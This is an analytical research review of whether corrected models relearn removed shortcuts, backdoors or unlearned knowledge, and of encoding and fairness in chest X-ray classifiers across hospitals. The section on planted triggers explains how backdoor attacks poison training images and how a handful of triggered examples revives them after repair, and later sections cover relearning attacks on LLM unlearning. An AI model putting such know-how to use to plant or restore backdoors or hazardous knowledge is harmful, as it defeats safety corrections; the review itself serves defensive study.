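A relearning experiment trains a corrected model on data in which the artifact again predicts the label, and records how quickly the model starts to use the artifact. A control model that never learned the shortcut gets the same training. The relearning advantage is how much faster the corrected model starts to use the artifact than the control does. Suppose a corrected skin-lesion classifier and its control both mistake 5% of harmless timestamped lesions for melanoma at first, and the corrected one mistakes 40% of them after 50 steps of further training. If the control needs 200 steps to reach 40%, the corrected model relearns the shortcut four times as fast. If the control also needs only 50 steps, timestamps are easy to learn, and having learned the shortcut before made no difference to the speed.

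The control should have the same architecture, pretraining and amount of data as the corrected model, and differ only in that timestamps never predicted the diagnosis in its training set. Both models should also rely on timestamps equally before retraining begins. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares checkpoints with nearly equal starting accuracies, because a rise in accuracy is otherwise hard to interpret. The learning rate matters too, since a rate that is too low for one model may suit the other. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) retrain every model at several rates and count only the fastest relearning for each.

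Such a control shows whether a model's history with the shortcut affects relearning speed, but not whether residual encoding is the reason, because timestamps may be as easy to decode from a network trained on randomly timestamped images as from the corrected one. Testing the role of encoding would require comparing relearning speed across corrected models that differ in decodability. Few experiments have measured both relearning speed and decodability.

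### Fine-tuning as a wrapper around old abilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) proposed an explanation of why removed behaviour might return quickly in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They argued that fine-tuning usually leaves a network's earlier computation running unchanged and adds a small transformation on top, which they call a wrapper.

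Their main experiment used a small transformer with about three million parameters. They pretrained it on several letter-string tasks, including counting how often a given letter occurs. In one version, 99.9% of the counting examples asked for the number of a's and only 0.1% for the number of b's. They then fine-tuned the model to count b's on strings that often or always contained exactly one more b than a. On those strings, the model could get the right answer by counting a's and adding one. The number of a's is an artifact here, and the shortcut is an old ability plus a small adjustment.

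When b's had been rare in pretraining, the model took the shortcut and did well only on test strings where the correlation held. It learned to count b's properly if they had been common enough in pretraining and the correlation in the fine-tuning data was imperfect.

To look for the wrapper, Jain and colleagues removed the neurons from the fine-tuned model that they expected would most reduce the error in counting a's. When the model had been fine-tuned at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count a's and lowered its accuracy on the new task. Deleting so few neurons seems unlikely to create a counting ability from nothing, although they were chosen using labelled examples of the old task, which makes the procedure itself a brief search for the old behaviour. Linear probes could also still recover the number of a's from the model's intermediate layers.

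Jain and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned models to count a's again, which they call reverse fine-tuning. The control model, which had learned to count b's but never a's, needed about 4,500 steps to reach perfect accuracy, and reached it only at the higher of two learning rates. The fine-tuned models needed 100 to 1,000 steps if b's had been common in pretraining and about 3,000 if they had been rare, so they learned 1.5 to 45 times as fast as the control. This advantage persisted when the researchers had trained the model to give wrong answers when asked for the number of a's.

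In a second set-up, they wrote a program for counting a's directly into a transformer's weights and then fine-tuned the model to count b's. A little further training at a very low learning rate revived the old ability when the fine-tuning had used a learning rate of 0.01, but not when it had used 0.1. Large enough changes to the weights can apparently destroy the old computation instead of just adding a wrapper around it.

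The ability that disappeared and returned in this experiment was legitimate, and the model learned the shortcut during fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues did not remove a shortcut and try to bring it back, but their results suggest that a correction made by gentle fine-tuning could leave a shortcut intact under a wrapper.

### Stories with and without twists

The same researchers ran a more realistic test on language models with 91 million parameters, trained to write children's stories on request, sometimes with a plot twist. They tried to remove the ability to write twists in three ways. Filtering trained the models further on stories without twists. Randomisation also added the request for a twist to stories that had none, so the models learned to ignore it. "Mix and match" also replaced requests for foreshadowing with requests for a twist. The control was a model pretrained without any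 twist stories.

All the models then trained on stories with twists. The table gives the percentage of generated stories that contained a twist, according to a classifier with 92% accuracy.

| Removal method | Start | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, higher learning rate | 44 | 81 | 81 | 82 |
| Randomisation, higher rate | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Mix and match, higher rate | 31 | 88 | 50 | 75 |
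| Filtering, lower rate | 69 | 88 | 75 | 94 |
| Randomisation, lower rate | 12 | 44 | 81 | 81 |
| Mix and match, lower rate | 50 | 81 | 62 | 81 |
| Control, no twists in pretraining | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

Only the two randomisation models started at the same 12% as the control, so only they can be compared directly with it. The others had kept part of the ability, which partly explains their higher scores after 30 steps. The randomisation models were ahead of the control after 30 and 300 steps, but the control had caught up by 3,000 steps.

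These percentages are also imprecise. All but one are multiples of 1/16, which suggests that each comes from about 16 stories. If so, only one of the four early comparisons (81% against 44% at 300 steps) shows a difference of more than two standard errors. The loss on stories with twists, which measures how well a model predicts their text, is stronger evidence. In the fine-tuned models, this loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached.

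Jain and colleagues also probed these models, using the same control. At the lower learning rate, none of the three methods removed much information about twists from the activations. At the higher rate, they removed somewhat more, but the loss was still limited. In these models, high decodability did accompany fast relearning.

However, a twist is much harder to learn than a timestamp. The control had to acquire a storytelling skill, but a network that has never used timestamps might learn to use them from a few examples. The relearning advantage could therefore be much smaller for simple artifacts.

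### Planted triggers in image classifiers

A year later, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested backdoor triggers, which are simple artifacts with an extreme effect. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a trigger, such as a small checkerboard patch in one corner, to some of the training images and usually changes their labels to a chosen class. The trained classifier works normally on clean images but assigns almost any image with the trigger to that class. The trigger overrides everything else in the image, whereas a timestamp only shifts a diagnosis. The attack success rate is the share of triggered images that the classifier assigns to the chosen class.

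Min and colleagues tested five methods for removing backdoors. ANP prunes neurons. I-BAU, FT-SAM and FST fine-tune the network on clean images. BTI reconstructs the trigger and fine-tunes the network on correctly labeled images that contain the reconstruction. The researchers then trained each repaired model for five epochs on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, one to ten of which contained the trigger.

Their two kinds of control were a network that had never seen the trigger and a backdoored network that they had fine-tuned on images with the real trigger and correct labels, which they call exact purification. The table gives the percentage attack success rates before and after the retraining, averaged over four types of trigger. The networks were ResNet-18s, and 5% of the original training images had contained the trigger.

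| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Exact purification | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| ANP | 1.5 | 83.9 |
| I-BAU | 2.9 | 98.3 |
| FT-SAM | 3.0 | 87.3 |
| FST | 0.7 | 93.9 |
| BTI | 1.5 | 92.1 |

Before retraining, the attack success rate did not show which models would relearn the backdoor. FST scored as well as a network that had never had one. Across all the datasets and architectures tested, retraining brought the average attack success rate back to about 82% for ANP and 85% for FST, two of the best methods at the time. With the checkerboard patch, five triggered images were enough to restore a 100% success rate in all five repaired CIFAR-10 models, while the clean network's rate stayed at 0.2%.

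The gap between the corrected and clean networks is smaller when measured by the number of examples each needs. Min and colleagues used only five patched images because ten would have substantially raised the backdoor's success rate in the clean network too. So a network that never had the backdoor needs at most about twice as many examples to start learning it. If a hospital's new data contained hundreds of melanomas with timestamps, a corrected classifier and one that had never used timestamps might both learn the shortcut. The corrected classifier's faster relearning matters most when the artifact is rare in the new data or the further training is short.

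Most of the triggered images also had wrong labels. If a patched photograph of a dog is labeled "airplane", its valid features don't predict the label, so the model makes a large error that only the trigger can reduce. An ordinary artifact should be relearned more slowly, because a timestamped image of a melanoma is correctly labeled and a good classifier needs little help from the timestamp. However, one of the four attacks leaves the labels correct, and two triggered images restored its success rate to 90% or more in all five repaired models.

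Min and colleagues acknowledge that exact purification is impractical against an unknown attacker, because the defender has to know the trigger. Developers of a skin-lesion classifier, however, often know the artifact. If it is a timestamp, they can make the equivalent correction by pasting timestamps onto photographs of every diagnosis and fine-tuning on those images. The backdoor experiments suggest that this would make the shortcut harder to relearn than fine-tuning on clean images alone would.

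### Distance from the old weights

To explain the difference, Min and colleagues examined models between the backdoored network and each repaired one. If W₀ is the list of the backdoored network's weights and W₁ that of the repaired network's, the intermediate model is

W(t) = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁

The backdoor works at t = 0 but not at t = 1. For the repaired models that relapsed, the attack success rate exceeded 20% at some values of t below 0.5. After exact purification, it stayed low until t fell below about 0.2, where more than 80% of the mixture comes from the backdoored network. Min and colleagues conclude that the usual methods stop too soon, at weights from which a little training restores the backdoor.

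Their remedy, path-aware minimisation, fine-tunes the network on images with reconstructed triggers and correct labels. At each step it calculates the gradient at a point shifted back towards the old weights,

W + ρ(W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖

and uses this gradient to update W. The step size ρ sets how far back the point lies. Since the shifted model is more likely to respond to the trigger, the gradient continues to push against the backdoor after W itself has stopped responding.

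On the CIFAR-10 models in the table, this method reduced the attack success rate to 2.2%, and retraining raised it only to 4.6%. BTI, which also uses reconstructed triggers, ended at 92.1%, so the shifted gradient appears to account for most of the difference. The method lowered accuracy on clean images by about two points. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, it lowered accuracy by about five points, and the success rate for one type of trigger rose to 14% after retraining.

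Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about individual training images in *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025). They took 500 airplane photographs from CIFAR-10 that networks usually misclassify unless trained on them, and used a range of unlearning methods to remove their influence from a trained network. Accuracy on these photographs fell to about 50%, the same as for a network retrained from scratch without them. The researchers then fine-tuned the models only on the remaining training images. With several of the unlearning methods, accuracy on the forgotten photographs returned to nearly 100%, while the retrained network stayed at about 50%.

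The network relearned the forgotten images even though none of them was in the new data. This may be because the original weights fit the remaining training images well, so further training on those images moves the network back towards those weights. The recovery was weaker when Siddiqui and colleagues used held-out images instead. A shortcut might likewise return after fine-tuning on timestamp-free photographs from the original training set, although the gradient analysis of a two-input head predicts no relearning without a correlation. But Siddiqui and colleagues did not test an artifact. Their network had memorised unusual images, which may not behave like a rule that applies to many images.

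The distance between the original and unlearned weights predicted how well a method resisted relearning. Siddiqui and colleagues also increased this distance deliberately. One method adds random noise to every weight and then fine-tunes on the remaining data, and another includes the distance from the old weights in the training objective. Both resisted relearning much better than the existing methods, but they also lowered test accuracy.

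Siddiqui and colleagues often found no barrier between the original network and networks with poor resistance, meaning that accuracy did not drop along the straight line between them in weight space. Min and colleagues, however, found a barrier between the backdoored network and every repaired one, including those that relapsed, so a barrier is not enough for resistance. Siddiqui and colleagues also considered distance in weight space the more reliable predictor, because a method designed to create a barrier without much distance resisted relearning less well.

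### Equal outputs, unequal relearning

The clearest evidence that a model's present behaviour does not determine its relearning speed comes from language models. Lee and colleagues trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean text, and a control on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the control's outputs in both languages until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. When they next trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

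They also trained a third network, starting from random weights, to reproduce the same outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the control. The two imitators had the same target behaviour but different starting weights, so the advantage must have come from something the bilingual model's weights had retained. A similar arithmetic experiment, which aimed to remove multiplication and division, gave the same result.

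Copying a model into a new network takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues also tried mixing the old weights with noise before the copying stage. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on filtered data, with 60–80% of the compute. Siddiqui and colleagues used a similar noise method, and in both cases disrupting the old weights more led to slower relearning.

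### How much a new head recovers

The most recent test with a suitable control retrains only the head. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) studied image classifiers that had unlearned a whole class, and used no images to bring the class back. They generated random vectors in the encoder's output space and classified them with the head. They kept the head's labels for the vectors it classified with high confidence, assigned the forgotten class's label to those with the lowest confidence, and trained the head on both sets.

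They score the outcome by combining two quantities. R_f is the gain in accuracy on the forgotten class, and R_r is 1 minus any loss of accuracy on the other classes:

relearning score = 2R_f R_r / (R_f + R_r)

A network retrained without the class goes through the same procedure, and its score is subtracted from that of the unlearned network. This correction matters because, on CIFAR-10, the retrained ResNet-18's average accuracy on a class it had never seen rose from zero to 33%. Accuracy also recovered to 33% after unlearning with SCRUB, which pushes the model's outputs on the forgotten data away from the original ones. It rose to 96% with Bad Teacher and 95% with DELETE, far above the control's 33%.

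On Tiny-ImageNet, Dehghani and colleagues report the largest amount by which each method's accuracy after relearning exceeded the control's on any class. This was positive for all ten methods, but average accuracy exceeded the control's 39% for only two. Most of the methods therefore left some classes easier to recover than in a retrained network, but did not make classes easier to recover on average.

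SCRUB also shows why a test that retrains only the head may not predict what happens when the whole network trains. On CIFAR-10, it was no easier to reverse than the control in Dehghani and colleagues' test, but it relapsed almost completely when Siddiqui and colleagues fine-tuned every layer. The comparison is loose because one study removed whole classes and the other removed individual images.

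### Relearning in large language models

Other tests from 2025 and 2026 confirm that unlearning is often easy to reverse, although many lack a control model that never learned the material. In one experiment in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), the language model Yi-6B's accuracy on the forgotten material fell from 78.9% to zero after unlearning, then returned to 78.2% after relearning. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on 10% or 30% of the forgotten facts also brought back many of the others. *BLADE* (2026) introduces a newer method but finds that unlearning still weakens, with both its own method and a competing one, after a single epoch of training on the forgotten data.

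Studies disagree about whether fine-tuning on harmless new data is enough to bring back forgotten content. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that models tend to recover it after fine-tuning on separate, benign text. *BLUR* (2025) also finds some recovery from benign data, with more when the new data overlap with the data used for unlearning. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports that format can matter as well. For a shortcut based on camera timestamps, the corresponding question is how closely a new camera's timestamps must resemble the old ones to revive it.

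Siddiqui and colleagues explain that controls are difficult for language models because it is hard to identify every training example that contributed to a piece of knowledge, and so to know what to exclude from a control's training data. When a control is available, it can reverse the conclusion. *UNO* (2025) retrained image generators to produce a forgotten class again. Every unlearned model recovered less than the retrained control on handwritten digits, and more than the control on faces. Without the control, both results would have looked like hidden knowledge coming back. Each figure comes from a single run.

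### Whether the resistant models had lost the encoding

Decodability is a useful warning sign only if models that resist relearning also encode the artifact less. Min and colleagues' evidence is about weights and predictions, so it doesn't show whether exact purification removed the trigger from the representation or only moved the network further from its old weights.

A small example shows how these two possibilities are related. Suppose a timestamp changes the logit by u·m·v, where v is how strongly the early layers detect it, m is how strongly the middle layers pass it on, and u is its weight in the head. With the shortcut in place, all three are 1. One correction sets u to zero, and another also reduces m to 0.1. Neither corrected model uses the timestamp, and a probe on the early layers finds it equally easily in both. But the second model is further from the old weights (a distance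 of 1.35 instead of 1), and its first training step restores only a hundredth as much of the timestamp's effect on the logit. In this example, the model with the weaker encoding is also the one that moved further, but only a probe placed after the middle layers and sensitive to the signal's strength would detect the weaker encoding.

Some experiments support treating decodability as a warning. In Jain and colleagues' counting task, probe accuracy for the number of a's fell only when b's had been rare in pretraining and the model was fine-tuned at the higher learning rate. Relearning also took longest when b's had been rare. Dehghani and colleagues plotted the representations of one forgotten CIFAR-10 class. After unlearning with Bad Teacher, the class's images still formed a compact cluster, and a retrained head recognised 99.8% of them. After Negative Gradient+, the images were scattered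 among other classes, and a retrained head recognised 11%.

Circuit Breakers, one of the methods that relapsed in Siddiqui and colleagues' experiments, directly pushes the representations of the forgotten images away from the original ones. Its relapse shows that moving an encoding does not prevent relearning. But a representation can change a lot and still contain the same information, so the result leaves open whether removing the encoding would prevent it.

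Probing the models that resisted Min and colleagues' retraining would help to show whether high decodability of the patch predicts that the shortcut will return. Those models may well still encode the patch, because exact purification trains the network to give correct labels and doesn't require it to stop detecting the patch. If a probe found the patch as easily in them as in the models that relearned the shortcut, high decodability would wrongly flag some of the safest models. If the probe found it less easily, decodability would be a substitute for a relearning test that needs less compute.

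None of these studies retrained a classifier that had been corrected with a concept activation vector, the approach used by the ClArC methods. The closest is *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), which uses concept vectors for qualities such as truthfulness to make language models unlearn hazardous knowledge. Fine-tuning on a few examples of the forgotten or related material restored the knowledge whichever vector was used, but fine-tuning on unrelated material did not. However, those vectors represent the concept the method steers the model towards, not an artifact it tries to remove.

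For ClArC, the algebra gives testable predictions. RR-ClArC leaves the encoding at the chosen layer unchanged, so a new linear head on that layer should relearn the timestamp as fast as one on the uncorrected encoder. P-ClArC removes part of the timestamp's shift, and the initial speed of relearning depends on the square of the shift that remains. If the vector it projects out has a cosine of 0.9 with the true direction and the projection stays in place, that speed should fall to 19% of the uncorrected value. With a cosine of 0.6, it should fall only to 64%.

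## Comparisons of models across hospitals and other deployment settings

A hospital that buys a classifier often runs it without further training, on patients and scanners that differ from the developer's. Relearning experiments don't cover this situation. A frozen model can rely on a shortcut at the new site only if the correction didn't fully remove it, but residual encoding might still help predict which models will perform unequally across patient groups there. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested this idea on chest X-ray classifiers in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024).

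### Encoding and fairness in 3,456 models

Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 357,167 X-rays from Boston. Each network learned one of four tasks: detecting an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), fluid around the lungs (effusion) or a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), or recognising an image with no finding. The researchers studied four attributes: age, sex, race, and sex and race combined. For each combination of task and attribute, they used six training algorithms with 12 settings each, and ran each setting three times.

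One of the six algorithms was ordinary training. Two others changed how much each group influenced training, one by resampling the groups to equal size and the other by group DRO. Two adversarial methods, DANN and CDANN, trained the encoder to hide the attribute, and CDANN also took the diagnosis into account. The sixth averaged the network's weights over the course of training, a general technique that does not use group information.

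Yang and colleagues measured encoding with a logistic-regression probe for each attribute. They measured unfairness by the fairness gap, the difference between two groups in how often the classifier misses disease. This rate is the false-negative rate for the three diseases and the false-positive rate for "no finding", where a false positive means that the model labels a sick patient healthy. They compared patients aged 80–100 with those aged 18–40, Black with White patients, women with men, and Black women with White men.

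On the Boston data, the gaps between age groups reached 30 percentage points. Models that encoded an attribute more strongly also had larger gaps:

| Task | Attribute | Correlation between encoding and fairness gap |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No finding | Sex and race | 0.81 |
| Cardiomegaly | Age | 0.81 |
| Effusion | Race | 0.71 |
| Pneumothorax | Sex | 0.59 |

Judging from the published P values, each correlation appears to be based on only about 24 to 34 data points, far fewer than one would expect from the total number of models. However, the researchers also trained networks to predict 14 labels at once and again found a positive correlation for every combination of task and attribute.

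In Boston, ordinary cardiomegaly models had a gap of about 20 points between the oldest and youngest patients. Some models corrected with group DRO or DANN closed that gap and had a similar overall AUROC to the ordinary models.

### Choosing a model for another hospital

Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on five other collections: CheXpert from Stanford, NIH and SIIM from Bethesda in Maryland, PadChest from Alicante and VinDr from Hanoi. Models that diagnosed better in Boston also diagnosed better elsewhere, but models that were fairer in Boston were not reliably fairer elsewhere. The correlation between fairness gaps in Boston and at the external sites ranged from 0.98 for effusion and age to −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race. In 5 of the 16 combinations of task and attribute it was negative, meaning that models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have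 larger gaps at the external sites. In three more, it was positive but below 0.5.

A developer who has only the Boston data therefore needs another way to choose a model. The researchers kept every model whose AUROC was within 5% of the best ordinarily trained model's and applied eight selection rules. They compared each rule's choice with the "oracle" choice, the model with the smallest gap in the external data, across 42 combinations of external collection, task and attribute. Choosing the model whose encoder predicted the attribute least accurately gave a smaller average gap than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. In a separate comparison of the six algorithms, DANN came closest to the oracle.

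The P value for the comparison between the two selection rules, about 10⁻⁹³, overstates the evidence. The researchers used a rank-sum test, which cannot give a P value below about 6 × 10⁻²⁵ with 42 values on each side. They probably compared 1,000 bootstrap averages for each rule, all resampled from the same 42 results. If so, the P value means that a random average for the low-encoding rule beats one for the small-gap rule about 76% of the time. That is a modest advantage, although a test that paired the two rules within each setting might give a clearer result.

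Some of the 42 settings also contain little information. Among the external collections, only CheXpert records race, so all eight settings that involve race come from one site. About 44 of VinDr's 6,354 images (0.7%) show a collapsed lung, and only 5.1% of all its images are of patients aged 80 or over. If the condition were equally common at every age, the miss rate for that group would depend on two or three images.

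The small-gap rule may have done worse partly because of chance. The researchers trained 216 networks for each task and attribute, and the smallest measured gap among them is probably due in part to luck, which doesn't transfer to another hospital. A probe's accuracy depends on every test image, so it fluctuates less than a gap between two subgroups. Low encoding could be a better guide simply because researchers can measure it more precisely.

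### Other differences between the models

Encoding varied in this study because training varied. DANN weakens the encoding of an attribute, but it can also change which signs of disease the encoder learns. The 12 settings differed in learning rate, weight decay and options specific to each algorithm. If stronger weight decay both weakened the encoding and made a network less sensitive to scanner differences, low encoding would correlate with fairness at other hospitals without causing it.

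Unlike artifacts such as timestamps, demographic attributes can affect a patient's risk of disease. Age changes both this risk and the appearance of the chest, so an encoder that represents disease well will usually encode some information about age. Yang and colleagues point out that sex directly affects how common some diseases are, such as breast cancer, and that race may affect disease indirectly through socioeconomic status. A fairness gap doesn't directly measure whether a model uses a demographic attribute. Such use is hard to measure directly because a researcher can't change only a patient's age in an X-ray.

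The study also did not track any corrected model in clinical use. Its external results come from archived images and models with fixed weights. They are evidence about which models are fair at a new site, but not about whether a shortcut returned after a correction.

### How a gap can open in an unchanged model

Yang and colleagues give a formula that separates the gap at a new hospital into three parts. For the error rates of women and men, it is

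gap at new site = gap at home + (change in women's error rate) − (change in men's error rate)

They applied it to a "no finding" model that they had trained in the ordinary way on CheXpert and tested on MIMIC-CXR. The gap in false-positive rates between women and men was −0.1 percentage points at Stanford (CheXpert) and 3.2 in Boston (MIMIC-CXR). The rate was higher in Boston by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men. (Because of rounding, these figures give a Boston gap of 3.0 rather than 3.2.) Nobody had corrected this model, so the new gap can't be the return of a corrected shortcut.

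Image quality alone can produce such a gap. In the two-input skin classifier, suppose the lesion score is +1 for melanoma and −1 for a harmless lesion, plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the timestamp has zero weight. The classifier then makes errors on 16% of patients in every group. If a new hospital photographs older patients at the bedside with a worse camera that doubles the noise's standard deviation, their error rate rises to 31% while younger patients' stays at 16%, a 15-point gap to which the timestamp contributes nothing.

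Changes in prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease, affect some measures of fairness but not others. A false-negative rate describes only patients with the disease, and a false-positive rate only patients without it. At a fixed threshold, neither depends on prevalence, as long as the sick and healthy patients in each group look the same as before. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) proved the equivalent result for representations and simulated changes in prevalence on tabular data rather than medical images. In models whose representations they had aligned across groups within each outcome class (the counterpart of a diagnosis), these changes shifted the gap in error rates only from 0.05 to 0.03, but increased the gap in the rate of positive predictions from 0.01 to 0.32.

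Predictive values depend strongly on prevalence. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of patients with a disease and wrongly flags 20% of those without it, in both sexes. If 60% of the men at a hospital have the disease but only 10% of the women do, then 87% of the men the classifier flags have the disease, compared with 33% of the women it flags.

Prevalence can also affect error rates indirectly, because hospitals may adjust the decision threshold for it. Suppose healthy women's scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and healthy men's have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 2. A threshold of 1 gives both groups a false-positive rate of 16%, but lowering it to 0 raises the rate to 50% for women and 31% for men. Yang and colleagues chose the threshold for each dataset by maximising the F1 score, which depends on prevalence, so threshold differences may explain part of the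 gaps they found.

They also rebalanced the test data so that age, race and disease prevalence no longer varied together. This reduced some gaps, such as the one between races for "no finding", but considerable gaps remained for other combinations.

The formula measures how each group's error rate changed but doesn't identify the cause. If a correction had left a small weight on some sex-related feature, and a new scanner made that feature more prominent, the formula could give the same numbers as it would if image quality had declined. If the shortcut were a timestamp, a developer could distinguish the two causes by testing the model on each image from the new hospital with and without the timestamp.

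### Varying the encoding deliberately

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, avoided some of the ambiguity of comparing differently trained models by controlling the encoding themselves. They gave one encoder two heads, one to detect effusion and one to predict the patient's age, and multiplied the training signal from the age head by a chosen factor. A positive factor strengthens the encoding of age, a negative one weakens it, and zero gives ordinary training. They trained 125 models, using 25 factors with five random seeds each, and kept the training otherwise the same. If an age shortcut causes a model's unfairness, models with weaker age encoding should be systematically fairer.

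After training, they fitted a linear probe for age to each encoder. For ordinary effusion models, the probe's average error was 11.9 years, compared with 6.4 for a network trained directly on age and 13.6 for always guessing the average age. They measured unfairness by how steeply a model's true-positive and false-positive rates changed with age.

The experiment used the original NIH X-rays and two subsamples, one chosen to enlarge the age difference between patients with and without effusion and the other to approximately remove it. A negative correlation in the table means that models with weaker age encoding were fairer.

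| Training data | Average age difference | Correlation between age-prediction error and unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.67 |
| Balanced | About 0 | 0.12 (not significant) |

The effect of encoding on fairness thus depended on how strongly age predicted the diagnosis in the training data. Brown and colleagues also compared models from the two subsamples that encoded age about equally well, with errors between 8.5 and 9.5 years, and so would have had similar probe scores. Performance changed by 1.6% per decade of age in the balanced models and by 47% in the biased ones.

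For race and cardiomegaly on CheXpert, stronger encoding again correlated with greater unfairness (correlation 0.47). Some models with weaker encoding were fairer than the ordinary models and just as accurate.

Brown and colleagues also tested a skin classifier that detected acne much less reliably in older patients. Varying the model's encoding of age had no significant effect on this disparity (correlation −0.18, P = 0.07), and they concluded that shortcut learning was probably not the main cause. Acne may look different in older patients, or their labels or images may be poorer. But the correlation is almost as strong as the −0.22 they counted as evidence of a shortcut in the original effusion data, so this result is only weak evidence that the acne model had no shortcut.

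This design is better than a correlation because the researchers set the strength of the encoding and kept the architecture, task and data the same. It still can't isolate the attribute completely, because reversing the age head's training signal can also remove signs of disease that vary with age. On the original effusion data, reversing the signal lowered diagnostic performance. The test images also came from the same source as the training images, so the experiment doesn't show whether weaker encoding protects fairness at another hospital.

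### What a frozen-encoder test can establish

Gichoya and colleagues trained a new head to predict race from a frozen disease classifier. Because it succeeded, they inferred that such classifiers were likely to use racial cues in their decisions. Glocker, Jones and colleagues repeated the test with controls in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021; published in a medical journal in 2023). The table gives the AUROC for recognising each racial group in CheXpert from four frozen encoders.

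| Encoder | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on X-rays of all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained on X-rays of White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The ImageNet encoder had never processed an X-ray, so it can't have learned a shortcut from race to lung disease, but race was as easy to decode from it as from the disease models. Decoding race from a disease model therefore can't establish that the model uses race, or even that training on diseases taught it to encode race. Yang and colleagues also started from ImageNet weights, so some of the encoding they measured was probably present before they trained their networks on chest X-rays. Differences in encoding between their models may still be informative, but the absolute level is hard to interpret without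 a control like the ImageNet encoder.

Glocker and colleagues used other methods to look for signs that disease models use race. They added heads for race and sex to a disease model and trained all the heads together. Disease detection remained about as accurate as before, and race varied mainly along different directions from disease in the resulting representation. They found no strong evidence that the disease models used race, but they warn that inspecting plots can miss weak associations.

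They also examined where the gaps between groups came from. At a threshold that gave a 20% false-positive rate across all patients, the rate for Black patients on the "no finding" task was 23% in CheXpert and 25% in MIMIC-CXR. When the researchers tested each hospital's model on the other hospital's images, the pattern of gaps depended largely on the test images rather than the model. When they resampled the test images so that the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease prevalence, the "no finding" gaps in CheXpert seemed to disappear. Matching for age may have mattered most, since Black patients in CheXpert were five to eight years younger on average and the model tended to score younger patients as healthier.

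After resampling, the models still detected effusion less often in Black patients, and in CheXpert they also separated sick from healthy Black patients less well. These disparities could reflect a shortcut, label errors or too few training images. The swap and the resampling are more informative about causes than Yang and colleagues' correlations, because each changes only the model or only the patients.

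### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated Yang and colleagues' selection test. Newer results on encoding and fairness conflict. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) reports that a general-purpose chest X-ray model missed disease more often in female, younger and Black patients across five public datasets from several countries. The model also encoded race and other attributes much more strongly than radiologists could recognise them. This fits the earlier correlation but doesn't show whether the model would be fairer if it encoded these attributes less strongly.

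Parikh and colleagues weakened the encoding of sex in a CheXpert experiment on edema, after removing half of the positive images of women. Two corrections each lowered the AUROC for decoding sex from 0.98 to about 0.6. The gap in error rates fell from 0.10 to 0.05 with one correction and to 0.02 with the other. These results agree with the Boston correlations, although the paper argues against demographic invariance as a goal, and the tests did not use a second hospital.

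Two other studies found no such relationship. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, 2026) compared layers of Rad-DINO, a frozen X-ray encoder. The early layers encoded race most weakly but produced the largest gaps between groups.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared nine frozen encoders on MIMIC-CXR in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. In six of them, they subtracted the part of each representation that a linear regression could predict from race, then trained a new diagnostic head. Race had been decodable with an average AUROC of 0.83, yet removing that part lowered diagnostic AUROC by only 0.0015 on average. The gap between racial groups barely changed, from 0.071 to 0.070. A smaller check on CheXpert Plus, a Stanford collection, also found little linear use of race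 and a persistent gap.

These findings don't directly contradict the selection result. Kim and colleagues measured gaps in AUROC, which doesn't depend on a decision threshold, whereas Yang and colleagues measured missed diagnoses at a particular threshold. The subtraction also removed only linear information, and a small neural network could still decode race with an AUROC of 0.91. But these findings and Gupta's result make it doubtful that a hospital could choose the fairest of several ready-made encoders by picking the one that encodes race least.

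*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) illustrates how comparing only a few models can mislead. It ranked three X-ray encoders by how strongly they encoded demographics and by how much private information they leaked, and the two rankings matched. Within each encoder, however, patients whose demographics were encoded more strongly did not have more private information leaked. The study measured privacy rather than fairness, but the same caution applies to ranking models by fairness.

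Hospitals also change over time. *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification* (2025) compared X-rays from Boston with a collection from US veterans' hospitals. Performance changed little on unseen datasets, except for a few labels. Among the subgroups tested, the largest differences were between study years. A single check at installation may therefore miss later problems, whether or not they involve a shortcut.

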